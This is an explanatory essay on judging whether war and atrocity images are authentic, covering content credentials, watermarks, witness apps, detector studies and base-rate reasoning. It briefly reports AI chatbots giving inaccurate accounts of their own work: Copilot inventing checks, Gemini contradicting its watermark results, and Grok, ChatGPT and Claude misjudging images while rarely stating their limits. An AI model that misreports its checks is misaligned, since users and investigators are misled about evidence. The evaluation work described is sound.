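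An assistant must also report honestly which of these steps it performed. Because a model can invent checks, as Copilot did, the list of steps should come from the software's record. A useful reply would separate checks that produced a result, those that produced nothing, and those the assistant never attempted.

Early in its work on the Zelevet video, an assistant might honestly have said that the ridge appeared to match one near the town, but that it had not yet compared the buildings with satellite images or measured the shadows. It could have added that the government called the video fake, while Amnesty's analysis pointed to Cameroonian soldiers. The user would then know what to check next, and a second investigator could repeat the ridge comparison.

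Sometimes the assistant should withhold part of a finding. Geolocation can show where a massacre took place, but it can also lead the police to the person who filmed it. Anthropic measured geolocation because armies and intelligence agencies use it to find people. OHCHR tells investigators to leave out details that could put witnesses at risk. If someone in Shiraz filmed blood on the pavement from a bedroom window, an assistant can say that the street is consistent with Shiraz without giving the address.

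## The view that trust should rest on a recorded origin

If forgers can copy a street and its shadows, an assistant may do better to check how a file was made. On this view, it should rely on data that a device or program recorded when creating the file. A camera can sign a photograph at the moment of capture, and an image generator can mark its own output, so nobody has to judge the picture by eye.

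Erfan Kouchari, an Iranian photojournalist, could have used such a record in March 2026. He had photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, and the purported heatmaps were presented as proof that his pictures were AI-generated. As anlen and Alimardani recount, he posted his originals beside the heavily processed versions, and both showed the same three people in the same positions. He wrote that even raw files would not convince his accusers, and later deleted the post. anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies require content credentials, which would have recorded his edits in the files.

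### How a camera signs a photograph

Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The process has five steps:

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as when and where it took it.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores it with the statements.
3. It signs the bundle with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret can produce it.
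4. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed bundle, which lists changes such as a crop or the use of AI. If someone combines several pictures, the program records each one as an ingredient.
5. The viewer's software computes the hash again and checks the signatures. If anyone has changed the picture or the statements without signing again, the hashes no longer match.

A valid result shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statements are true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, makes the signer's identity the basis for trust, and a ministry can sign a staged film. A camera pointed at a screen would sign its photograph of a fabricated picture.

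The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a photograph in a program that doesn't follow the standard, the next program to sign the file implicitly certifies the crop, even though its user may never have seen the full frame.

### How a generator marks a picture

Content credentials are data attached to a picture, so a screenshot loses them. With a watermark such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, the generator instead adds a pattern to the pixels that people cannot see, and a matching detector looks for it. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark in a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital survived screenshots on Reddit and X.

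By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with its SynthID watermark, the marketing news site PPC Land reported. SynthID handles a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so a check can find a mark in ten seconds of audio and none in the pictures, which might mean someone added an AI voice to authentic footage. That month, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company's images would carry SynthID as well as content credentials. The watermark is more likely to survive than the credentials, which hold more detail.

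Finding a SynthID mark is much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the fake war pictures in circulation carry a readable mark, and that the detector wrongly reports a mark in 1 of every 10,000 authentic photographs. The detector is then 4,000 times as likely to report a mark in a fake as in an authentic photograph. If the probability of a fake was 20% beforehand, a reported mark raises it to about 99.9%. ALack of a mark is about 0.6 times as likely in a fake as in an authentic photograph, so it lowers the probability only to about 13%.

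Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users that if Gemini finds no mark, Google's AI did not make or edit the file. This is too strong, because the same page explains that heavy alteration can destroy a mark and that a small edit may not leave one. OpenAI's checking tool gives no firm conclusion when it finds no mark, which is a better rule for an assistant. Each company's tool also recognises only its own products' marks, so a search with one tool can miss another company's mark.

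### Two pictures of a survivor at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer who had also survived the attack of 7 October 2023, gave a television interview at the scene with his head bandaged and blood on his face. Over the next two days, people shared a picture of a make-up artist painting blood on a smiling man who looked like him, to suggest he had staged his injuries.

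Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* points out mangled lettering on the man's T-shirt and fused cars behind him. But Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and three free online detectors all called the picture real. ChatGPT and Claude praised its realistic details and said it was taken on a film or television set, which seemed to confirm that Ostrovsky was an actor. Gemini found a SynthID mark when Gizmodo asked it to look for one. NewsGuard identified the generator as Google's Nano Banana Pro.

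Grok made the opposite mistake, labelling an authentic photograph of the same survivor "staged" or "fake" in an answer that users shared, as AFP's Chopra reported in *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. Grok also described verified video of a bystander taking a gun from one of the attackers as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree.

The watermark could correct only the first of these errors. It showed that AI had made or edited the make-up picture, which therefore could not serve as evidence of staging. The absence of a watermark in the authentic photograph would not have proved it real, because a fake from a generator that did not use SynthID would also lack one. An assistant needed other evidence, such as the television interview, to defend the photograph.

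### When the chatbot garbles the result

Gemini was right about the Bondi picture, but it has also misreported what its detector found. In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest, altered to show her crying. The alteration was certain because the homeland security secretary had posted a version without tears less than an hour earlier. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how reporters asked Gemini about the picture three times. Gemini first said that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI. It then called the picture authentic without mentioning SynthID, and finally said that SynthID showed Google's AI had not made it. Outsiders could not tell which SynthID result was wrong.

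Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, traced another set of errors to a fault in Gemini. In each of four chats, he gave Gemini a real file and a generated file, varying the order. Every time, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second. Google fixed the fault that July. Until then, someone who checked a known fake and then an authentic massacre photograph in the same chat could have received a false "fake" verdict that appeared to come from a proper test.

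According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Gemini combines the watermark check with "its own reasoning". An assistant should report the watermark result separately from its reasoning and include the detector's output for each file.

### Apps for witnesses

Few cameras sign their pictures, but an app can give an ordinary phone a similar ability. The International Bar Association launched eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app for Android phones, in 2015. IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes* explains that the app records the time, the GPS position, the phone's movement, and nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks. The app also computes a hash of the file, which the system checks when the witness uploads it. The association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence*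 (2025) adds that the system then encrypts and stores the file, and logs everyone who opens it.

Courts have accepted this footage, but its role in atrocity convictions is less clear. In 2018, a court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two commanders of crimes against humanity in a case that included eyeWitness footage of a mass grave site. The full judgment was not yet available when JusticeInfo.net published *Mass atrocities?*, so nobody outside the court could tell how much the footage had contributed. The International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness* describes four more cases, three about compensation for damaged property and one about a late tax filing.

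ProofMode gives the witness more control over the data. Guardian Project's *ProofMode* explains that the app leaves the original photograph untouched and writes the supporting data to a separate file. The app can also sign the photograph with a key created on the phone, so the witness needs no account. She can publish the photograph and send the proof file only to an investigator she trusts. The signatures can link several recordings to one key, but they can't show who holds the phone.

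By autumn 2026, people had made 100,000 recordings with eyeWitness, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*. Google had marked about a million times as many AI-generated files. Most authentic footage of atrocities will therefore reach an assistant without a signed record of its capture.

C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, but adds that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has them. Suppose 2% of authentic phone videos arrive with valid credentials and no fakes do. A fake is then about 1.02 times (100 ÷ 98) as likely as an authentic video to lack credentials, so their absence is almost no evidence of fakery.

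### Certifying a picture that has no record

In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) propose a test for files that have no record of their origin. They argue that a generator could in principle reproduce an authentic picture exactly, so no one can determine a picture's origin from its pixels alone. Their test therefore checks only whether a known generator could have made the picture.

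The test runs an image generator backwards, using the picture and a written description of it to work out what random noise the generator would have needed to start from. It then runs the generator forwards from that noise to rebuild the picture, and scores how much the copy differs from the original in pixels, structure, perceived likeness and meaning. Generated images can usually be rebuilt more faithfully than photographs, so a high score is evidence that the picture is authentic.

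Hashmi and colleagues set a pass mark for each generator by scoring images they knew to be generated and choosing the level that only 1% of those images exceeded. A picture receives a certificate if it exceeds the pass mark for every generator in the test. Otherwise the system abstains and shows the copy as the reason, without calling the picture fake.

Ordinary detectors did badly by this standard. The best accuracy among twenty of them fell from 99.5% on images from generators released in 2022 to 76% on images from those released in 2026. One detector was 93% accurate overall, but when Hashmi and colleagues allowed it to pass only 1% of the fakes, it could certify almost no authentic pictures. Barely visible changes to the images brought all twenty below 2% accuracy. The new test withstood such changes once its threshold was made slightly stricter, but it offers no such guarantee against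 spliced pictures, screenshots or real photographs edited with AI.

The low error rate requires many abstentions. Hashmi and colleagues scored 3,000 pictures from Reddit and found that 1,116 exceeded the pass mark for a 2022 generator, but only 55 to 79 exceeded those for 2024 generators. They conclude that pictures are becoming harder to verify. However, they rebuilt the pictures with only one generator and applied all the pass marks to its scores, which weakens the comparison. The collection also included memes and digital artwork, so the results don't show how many authentic photographs would pass.

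If 2.6% of authentic photographs passed (79 in 3,000, the highest of the 2024 rates) and 1% of generated images did too, an authentic photograph would be only 2.6 times as likely as a generated image to get a certificate. An abstention would be almost no evidence either way, since about 97% of authentic photographs would also get one. Simple scenes are generally easier to rebuild, so the pictures from Shiraz that showed only blood on a pavement might well not get a certificate. Hashmi and colleagues call the authenticity of such pictures "plausibly deniable", a phrase that an accused government could easily quote as if it meant the pictures had been found to be fake.

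### Lost data and light edits

Alimardani and Rigot want platforms to stop stripping content credentials from uploaded files. C2PA's remedy for stripping is to keep a copy of the record online, where software can find it through a watermark or by matching the picture. But Gemini does not read records stored apart from the file. Google also warns that Gemini may call credentials invalid because of tampering, a software bug or an unsupported product. An assistant that reported "invalid" as "tampered with" could wrongly call real evidence fake because of a technical fault.

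Light AI edits cause a different problem. A SynthID mark means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of a file, so a real photograph can carry one. In April 2026, President Trump posted a collage of eight Iranian women with a claim that Iran was preparing to hang them. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, identifies all eight as women arrested or missing since the January protests, only one of whom had a confirmed death sentence. She thinks someone had used AI to retouch real photographs of them. Iran's judiciary dismissed the post as "fake news", and an Iranian embassy mocked it with a grid of eight AI-generated women. If someone had used Google's tools for both collages, a watermark check could have given the same result for each, while a complete edit history could have distinguished the retouched photographs from the generated images.

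These edits also make a watermark weaker evidence of fabrication. If 1% of authentic photographs carry a mark because someone has retouched them with Google's AI, a mark is only 40 times as likely in a fake as in an authentic photograph. That would lower the probability of a fake in the earlier example from 99.9% to about 91%. Someone could even try to discredit a real massacre photograph by asking Google's AI for a harmless change and posting the result, which might carry the watermark.

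An assistant should therefore say that AI made or edited this copy, and look for an earlier one. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, did this with a picture of Iranian protesters. It said an Israeli foreign ministry account had manipulated the picture, and found that it came from a genuine video of a protest in the city of Hamadan.

### What the record reveals about the witness

Recorded coordinates can endanger a witness, as geolocation can, and a guard searching phones at a checkpoint may recognise a capture app. Designers have tried to reduce these risks. C2PA does not require the creator's name, and eyeWitness accepts anonymous, encrypted uploads, according to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice*. These measures don't help people whose phones cannot run the tools. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) warned that "jailbroken" phones, whose owners have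 removed the manufacturer's restrictions, would not be able to capture verifiable recordings.

C2PA describes a compromise in which a witness sends signed footage to a human rights organisation, which removes the details that identify her and records the change in the credentials. Viewers can check that the file came from that organisation, but they have to trust its account of what it removed. An assistant should name the organisation and say that it withheld those details to protect the witness. If she strips the data herself before posting the video, the assistant will have no signed record and will need to check the place, the date and other recordings of the event.

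## Can a model tell from the image itself?

When a video has no signed record, and nobody has yet found its location or a second recording, an assistant may have only the pixels to judge by. The best models now detect AI generation better than most people do in some kinds of picture. But models differ greatly in how readily they label a picture AI-generated, and some very capable ones mislabel many real photographs. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the caption is true, and it was the caption that Gemini and Grok misjudged in the Minab case.

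### Two kinds of mistake

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study people who must decide whether something is there, such as a tumour on an X-ray. Here the signal is AI generation. When a judge calls an image AI, the verdict is a hit if the image is AI-generated and a false alarm if it is an authentic photograph. A false alarm is one form of false "fake" verdict.

The theory separates two properties that an accuracy figure mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a judge tells the two kinds of image apart. The response criterion, written c, is how readily the judge says "AI" rather than "real". Both come from the same two rates:

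d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge who guesses has a d′ of zero. The judge leans towards "AI" if c is negative and towards "real" if it is positive.

In an invented example, two judges each look at 100 AI-generated images and 100 authentic photographs. The first identifies 90 of the fakes but also calls 30 of the photographs AI, while the second identifies 70 fakes and calls 10 photographs AI. Both are right 160 times out of 200, and both have a d′ (ability to tell the two kinds apart) of about 1.8. But their criteria, which measure bias toward one answer, are about −0.4 and +0.4, and the first judge rejects three times as many real photographs. A test set made up mostly of fakes can hide a bias toward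 answering "AI" even more. If nine in ten images are fake, a judge who always answers "AI" is 90% accurate.

### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models the same 198 portraits. A third were real photographs, and ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made the rest from those photographs. Each model saw four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time and gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a one-sentence reason. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults each judged 20 portraits from the same pool. They were right 85% of the time overall, but average accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for people in their sixties.

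None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 clearly beat the young adults. Of five newer models tested in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%, with real and AI-generated portraits weighted equally. Fable 5 averaged 91.9% over five more runs with different examples. Sol's sensitivity was 3.1 and Fable 5's was 3.4, compared with 2.3 for people in their twenties.

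People of every age had a criterion near zero, which means they mistook real photographs for fakes about as often as they mistook fakes for real photographs. The models' criteria ranged from −1.10 to +1.45. Claude Opus 4.8, at the suspicious end, caught 96.2% of the AI portraits but recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, at the trusting end, accepted 98.5% of the real photographs but missed about four-fifths of the fakes. Their scores were 64.0% and 58.3%, and their calculated sensitivities were similar, at about 1.3 and 1.1. Even so, the two models would usually give opposite answers about a genuine photograph.

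Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to err in the other direction, toward calling images real, and labeled only one of the 66 real photographs as AI. The bias wasn't consistent within a company, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed little bias either way.

A bad criterion is easier to fix than poor sensitivity, at least in principle, because the model only needs a higher threshold of evidence before it labels an image "AI". The bell-curve model predicts that Fable 5, with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, would catch about 96% of the fakes and reject about 4% of the real photographs.

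The verdicts were also unstable. Across six runs with different labelled examples, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. Fable 5 did so on 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Terra on 36.7%. Some of this variation was random, since GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers when Kim and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, compared with an average of 11.4% when the examples changed. Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% with an identical prompt and 6.8% with different examples, so the examples clearly affected its answers.

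The models' reasons were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. About half mentioned skin or surfaces that looked too smooth. On AI portraits, answers that gave this reason were right 24 percentage points more often than average, but on real photographs they were right 78 points less often. Models mostly wrote "too smooth" when they answered "AI", whether or not the picture was real. The phrase was still slightly informative, because "AI" answers that included it were right 12 points more often than those that did not.

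Stated confidence was more useful in the July models. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, while for some June models confidence had exceeded accuracy by more than 20 points. But Sol's confidence was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

### Models that accept almost everything

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found the opposite tendency. They collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six AI generators to make 1,200 counterparts. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B judged all of them. In 800 decisions about authentic photographs, the four models never labeled one "AI".

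However, they missed more than half of the fakes and caught only 5.9% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, the hardest generator to detect. A new generator can quickly make a model much worse at spotting fakes. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), a test on faces, GPT-5 caught 91.9% of the fakes made by Gemini 2.5 but only 45.0% of those made by Gemini 3.

Tan and colleagues let the models answer "unsure", but only GPT-5.1 did, on 9 of 1,400 images. When it answered "real", 96% of its reasons were stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artefacts, which would fit almost any photograph.

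Asking several chatbots would have helped less than a user might expect. If the four models had made their mistakes independently, about 10% of the fakes would have got past all four, but 39% did. Agreement among the four chatbots is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be.

The 136 people in the same study made both kinds of mistake and rejected 35.8% of the authentic photographs. They did worst on real receipts, calling about half of them fake, often because the paper was creased or warped. This resembles the mistake about Saeed Ismail's blanket, where a flaw in the object looked like a flaw in the image.

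NewsGuard found that chatbots also often failed to recognize fake videos. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 20 videos of false claims, and removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. They then asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%.

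These figures count a refusal to answer as a failure, so they overstate the number of false "real" verdicts. But ChatGPT and Gemini did say that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. An OpenAI spokesman admitted to the testers that ChatGPT cannot tell whether AI made content, yet ChatGPT mentioned this limit in only 2.5% of the tests. All 20 videos were fake, so the test could not measure how often the chatbots would reject authentic footage.

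### A test on pictures that had circulated

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses images closer to those a user would send. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Public affairs and conflict is the largest category in both groups.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best overall. With captions and other post text cropped out, it detected 60.0% of the fakes and mislabeled 1.6% of the real photographs as AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol mislabeled 1.7% of the real photographs but detected only 40.5% of the fakes. FakeVLM, a model built for this task, detected 66.5% of the fakes but mislabeled about half of the real photographs.

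The general-purpose models often relied on what surrounded the picture. Yu and colleagues compared full and cropped versions of 126 fakes, and GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 61.9% to 34.1% after cropping. In one case it identified a fake by its visible Sora watermark, but accepted the same picture as plausible news footage without the watermark.

Models also used what they had learned about events. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. This knowledge helps when it is correct, but a model won't have learned about a massacre that happened yesterday, and it can reflexively doubt a real image because the event seems implausible.

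Small edits were the hardest to detect. The collection included 20 edited pictures whose originals Yu and colleagues had found, and for 17 of them, most of the models and detectors accepted both versions as real. A small edit, such as adding a weapon to a dead man's hand, may change the whole meaning of a picture.

### What could produce opposite leanings

Harder fakes explain part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected about 1.5% of the real portraits in Kim and colleagues' test and 1.7% of the real photographs in Yu and colleagues' test, so it trusted real pictures about equally in both. But its hit rate fell from 87% to 40.5%. With those rates, the formulas show its sensitivity dropping from 3.1 to about 1.9 and its criterion rising from +0.44 to about +1.2. A model can therefore appear to have become more trusting when only the fakes have improved. The same may be true of the four models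 that judged the damaged goods.

This can't explain why Opus 4.8 rejected two-thirds of the real portraits. The subject may have contributed, because a well-lit portrait with smooth skin and a soft background looks like what image generators often produce. The instructions also differed. Kim and colleagues showed each model two real and two AI-generated examples and made it choose one or the other, which may have led some models to expect many fakes, while Tan and colleagues gave no examples and allowed "unsure". But every model in the portrait test had the same instructions, and their criteria still ranged from one extreme to the other, so the models themselves must differ.

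Tan and colleagues suggest that training may penalise a model for confidently calling a real picture fake, and that training data may contain few images from the newest generators. Either would make a model more likely to call an image real. A model trained mainly to catch fakes could be more likely to call it fake. Outsiders can't check these explanations without knowing how the companies trained their models.

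Qwen3-VL-235B took both tests, which helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. It scored 87.1% on the portraits, so it must have caught at least 74% of the fakes there. On the damaged goods, it caught 32.4% of the fakes.

Opus 4.8's answers also changed with the task. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge from the image alone whether the situation it showed was factual, not whether AI had made it. Opus 4.8 accepted 69.8% of the pictures that outside evidence supported, more than twice the rate at which it had accepted real portraits as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 28.7%, and giving it search tools raised this by one percentage point. Some of the supported pictures were AI-generated images of real events, so a model that treats "generated" as meaning "false" would wrongly reject them. Zhipu's GLM-4.6V accepted 95.5%, and it had also shown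 a strong tendency to call the portraits real.

A developer therefore can't measure a model's leaning on portraits and assume it will be the same for war footage. Tan and colleagues' collection contains no crime scenes or injuries, and the portraits are sharp, still and centred on one face. A video of a killing may be dark and shaky, and may have passed through several messaging apps. Yu and colleagues' photographs are closer in subject, but they came with credits or archive records, so a low false-alarm rate on them is weak evidence of how a model would judge a villager's phone video.

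### Five detectors and the war in Iran

Detectors are narrower tools than chatbots. Companies train detectors on real and generated images to score how likely a new image is to be AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five detectors on 15 authentic pictures related to the war in Iran, taken from news organisations and Google Earth.

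They also used AI to make two edited versions of each picture. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site or a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how many pictures out of 15 each detector classified as AI-generated.

| Detector | Authentic pictures | Light edits | Edits that changed the meaning |
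|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |

NewsGuard's article gives inconsistent figures for Hive's last result, nine pictures and 73.33%, which would be 11 of the 15. Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the products reliably, but the two detectors that accepted every authentic picture also missed the most harmful edits.

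The detector AI or Not caught every edit that changed a picture's meaning and rejected only one authentic picture. It also flagged 13 lightly edited pictures, in which AI had mainly improved the lighting and blurred the background. It was correct that AI had been involved in all 13, but a reader who took "AI-generated" to mean that the event was invented would have been wrong about each of them.

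The companies also disagree about what a detector should flag. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said the company classifies a real image as manipulated if it detects an AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its base model is meant to flag fully generated or heavily edited images. The detectors gave differing results on 35 of the 45 pictures.

### Why damaged pictures look artificial

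Detectors generally rely on small statistical traces in texture and noise that people can't see. Compression discards fine detail, and blur smooths away the grain that a camera leaves. Both can make an authentic photograph look more like a generated one to a detector. Resizing, screenshots and messaging apps alter the image further.

ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false alarms. He added that news images from conflict zones "can often contain several of these qualities". Smoke, fire at night and a cheap phone would produce most of them without any AI.

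Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, tested this kind of damage on a much larger scale, applying 35 kinds of processing, including blur, noise and repeated compression, to real and generated images. Even mild processing sharply reduced detectors' performance, largely because they flagged more real images as generated. On the hardest set of processed images, the best conventional detector without extra training gave a generated image a more suspicious score than a real one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

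The file format alone can mislead a detector. If the real pictures in its training data were mostly in one format and the fakes in another, it may learn to recognise the format instead of the fakery. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports tests with 16 pairings of formats for real and generated images. On its worst pairing, a detector called NPR ranked a fake image as more suspicious than a real one only 13% of the time. Newer detectors did better, but OmniAID's score still fell from an average of 89% to 70% on its worst pairing.

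An assistant that runs a detector should therefore first look for the earliest, least processed copy of the image, and say which copy it tested. If it can find only a screenshot, it should give an "AI" result little weight.

### How people use detectors to discredit real evidence

In March 2026, false reports spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café to show that he was alive. Anti-Israel and pro-Iran users ran it through Hive, which rated it "likely to be AI-Generated" with a probability of 96.9%, and shared the result as proof of his death.

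Blachez and colleagues report that other images and videos from the same café confirmed the recording. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background. Hive made this mistake even though it had accepted all 15 of the ordinary, authentic photographs in NewsGuard's test. Its 96.9% was the software's score, not the probability that the video was fake, which also depended on other evidence. Watermark checks can produce the same kind of error. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool flagged five pictures whose posters said they had not used AI, and Google then updated the tool.

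Sometimes nobody has run a real detector. The purported heatmaps that people used against Erfan Kouchari's photographs of Niloofar Square came from an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist. The user posted them with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT and said the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images".

A forensic heatmap colours the parts of an image where software has found irregularities. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who examined these heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani, said they did not pick out any meaningful faults, and that detectors of AI-generated images typically assess the whole picture. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, thought AI had made the heatmaps themselves, pointing to a legend that read "Low / High / Map".

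Real forensic methods can mislead just as badly when someone applies them to the wrong file. On 9 March, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which re-saves a picture with compression and maps how much each area changes. A pasted-in area may change differently from the rest. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, and screenshots leave compression marks of their own. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay". The account's thread got more than 600,000 views on X.

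If a user shows an assistant a heatmap or a detector score, the assistant can ask which program produced it and from which copy of the picture. It should not treat another chatbot's opinion as a forensic test. In the Niloofar Square case, searching for other pictures of the scene would have been more useful. Hamid Vakili photographed it seconds after Kouchari, from a different position. He was working for the same agency, so the two were not fully independent, but his photographs gave people a second view to compare with the first.

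## How base rates should enter the judgement

The reliability of an assistant's verdict on a picture depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of AI-generated pictures in the group the picture comes from. The assistant can't determine this share from the picture alone. The same "AI" verdict can be probably right in a group where AI-generated pictures are common but probably wrong in one where they are rare.

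In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 flagged every fake as "AI", but also 22.7% of the real photographs. Its "AI" verdict is therefore about 4.4 times (100 ÷ 22.7) as likely for a fake as for a real photograph.

Suppose the model judges 1,000 war pictures, of which 50 are fake. It flags all 50 fakes as AI, along with about 216 of the 950 authentic pictures. A flagged picture therefore has a 50 in 266, or about 19%, chance of being fake. If 500 of the 1,000 are fake, the model flags all 500 and about 114 authentic pictures, and the chance rises to about 81%.

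The table repeats the calculation for two other models from the same test. The base rates are illustrative, and the error rates were measured on portraits, so these figures are not forecasts for war pictures.

| Share of fakes beforehand | Chance of a fake after "AI" from Claude Opus 4.8 | After "AI" from Claude Fable 5 | After "AI" from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 19% | 75% |
| 20% | 26% | 52% | 93% |
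| 50% | 59% | 81% | 98% |

Opus 4.8 mistook so many real portraits for AI images that its verdict hardly changes the odds. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures look much better, but they depend on a single mistake among 66 real photographs. Two more mistakes would have cut its 75% to about 50%. Fable 5 was also tested on so few photographs that its true false-alarm rate on such portraits could plausibly be between 14% and 34%, which would put the 19% at about 13% to 27%. Kim and colleagues note that these figures come from the worst of Fable 5's six runs.

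### Choosing the comparison group

Every picture belongs to many groups, each with its own share of fakes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. For atrocity pictures, statistics seldom exist for groups narrow enough to be relevant, so an assistant has to make a rough estimate and say that it is rough.

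In July 2025, pro-Israel accounts claimed that photographs of a severely thin two-year-old boy, Yazan, came from the 2016 famine in Yemen. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* reports that journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS found through a simple Google search that Omar Al-Qattaa had photographed Yazan for the news agency AFP on 23 July, in Gaza's Al-Shati refugee camp.

An uncredited copy of that photograph on X belongs with anonymous viral posts. Once someone has traced it to AFP, it belongs with agency photographs. Fakes should be much rarer in that group because agencies know their photographers and check what they send out, though the SalamPix affair shows that fakes still occur. Anyone can type "AFP" under a picture, so an assistant should confirm the credit before moving the photograph to that group. It shouldn't then count the credit as a separate clue, because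 the lower base rate of fakes already reflects it.

Official wartime releases need two base rates: how often the files are fabricated or altered, and how often the captions are wrong. Governments often have plenty of authentic footage to choose from and strong reasons to misdescribe it, so a low rate of fabricated files from a ministry would be no reason to trust its captions. Iran's foreign minister posted an authentic photograph of the Minab graves with a caption that was wrong about who had died. The White House, by contrast, altered a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

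Users mostly ask about pictures that somebody already doubts, and fakes are probably more common among these than among war pictures in general. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection for testing detectors, took its material from TrueMedia.org, a deepfake detection site, and from forums where people discuss content moderation. The share of fakes in such a collection reflects how common they are among items people found suspicious enough to submit, and would be far too high an estimate for a news agency's archive.

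How much a user's suspicion should raise the odds that a picture is fake depends on what caused the suspicion. Many of the pictures that people submit because the hands look wrong will be fake. An assistant that starts from that high base rate has already used some of the evidence in the hands, so it would overstate the odds of a fake if it then counted the hands at full strength. When people submit pictures because the victims belong to the side they oppose, the share of fakes may be hardly higher than in a random sample.

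### What the fact-checkers' figures count

Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, says that generative AI accounts for nearly half or more of the viral falsehoods his team debunks. This figure doesn't show what share of viral war pictures are fake, because it covers only falsehoods.

Suppose 1,000 atrocity pictures go viral. Of these, 900 are authentic and correctly described, 50 are old pictures with false captions, and 50 are AI-generated. Half of the falsehoods are AI-generated, matching Sardarizadeh's lower figure, but only 5% of all the pictures are. Someone who mistook the 50% for the base rate would think that a picture Fable 5 judged to be "AI" had an 81% chance of being AI-generated, when the right figure would be 19%.

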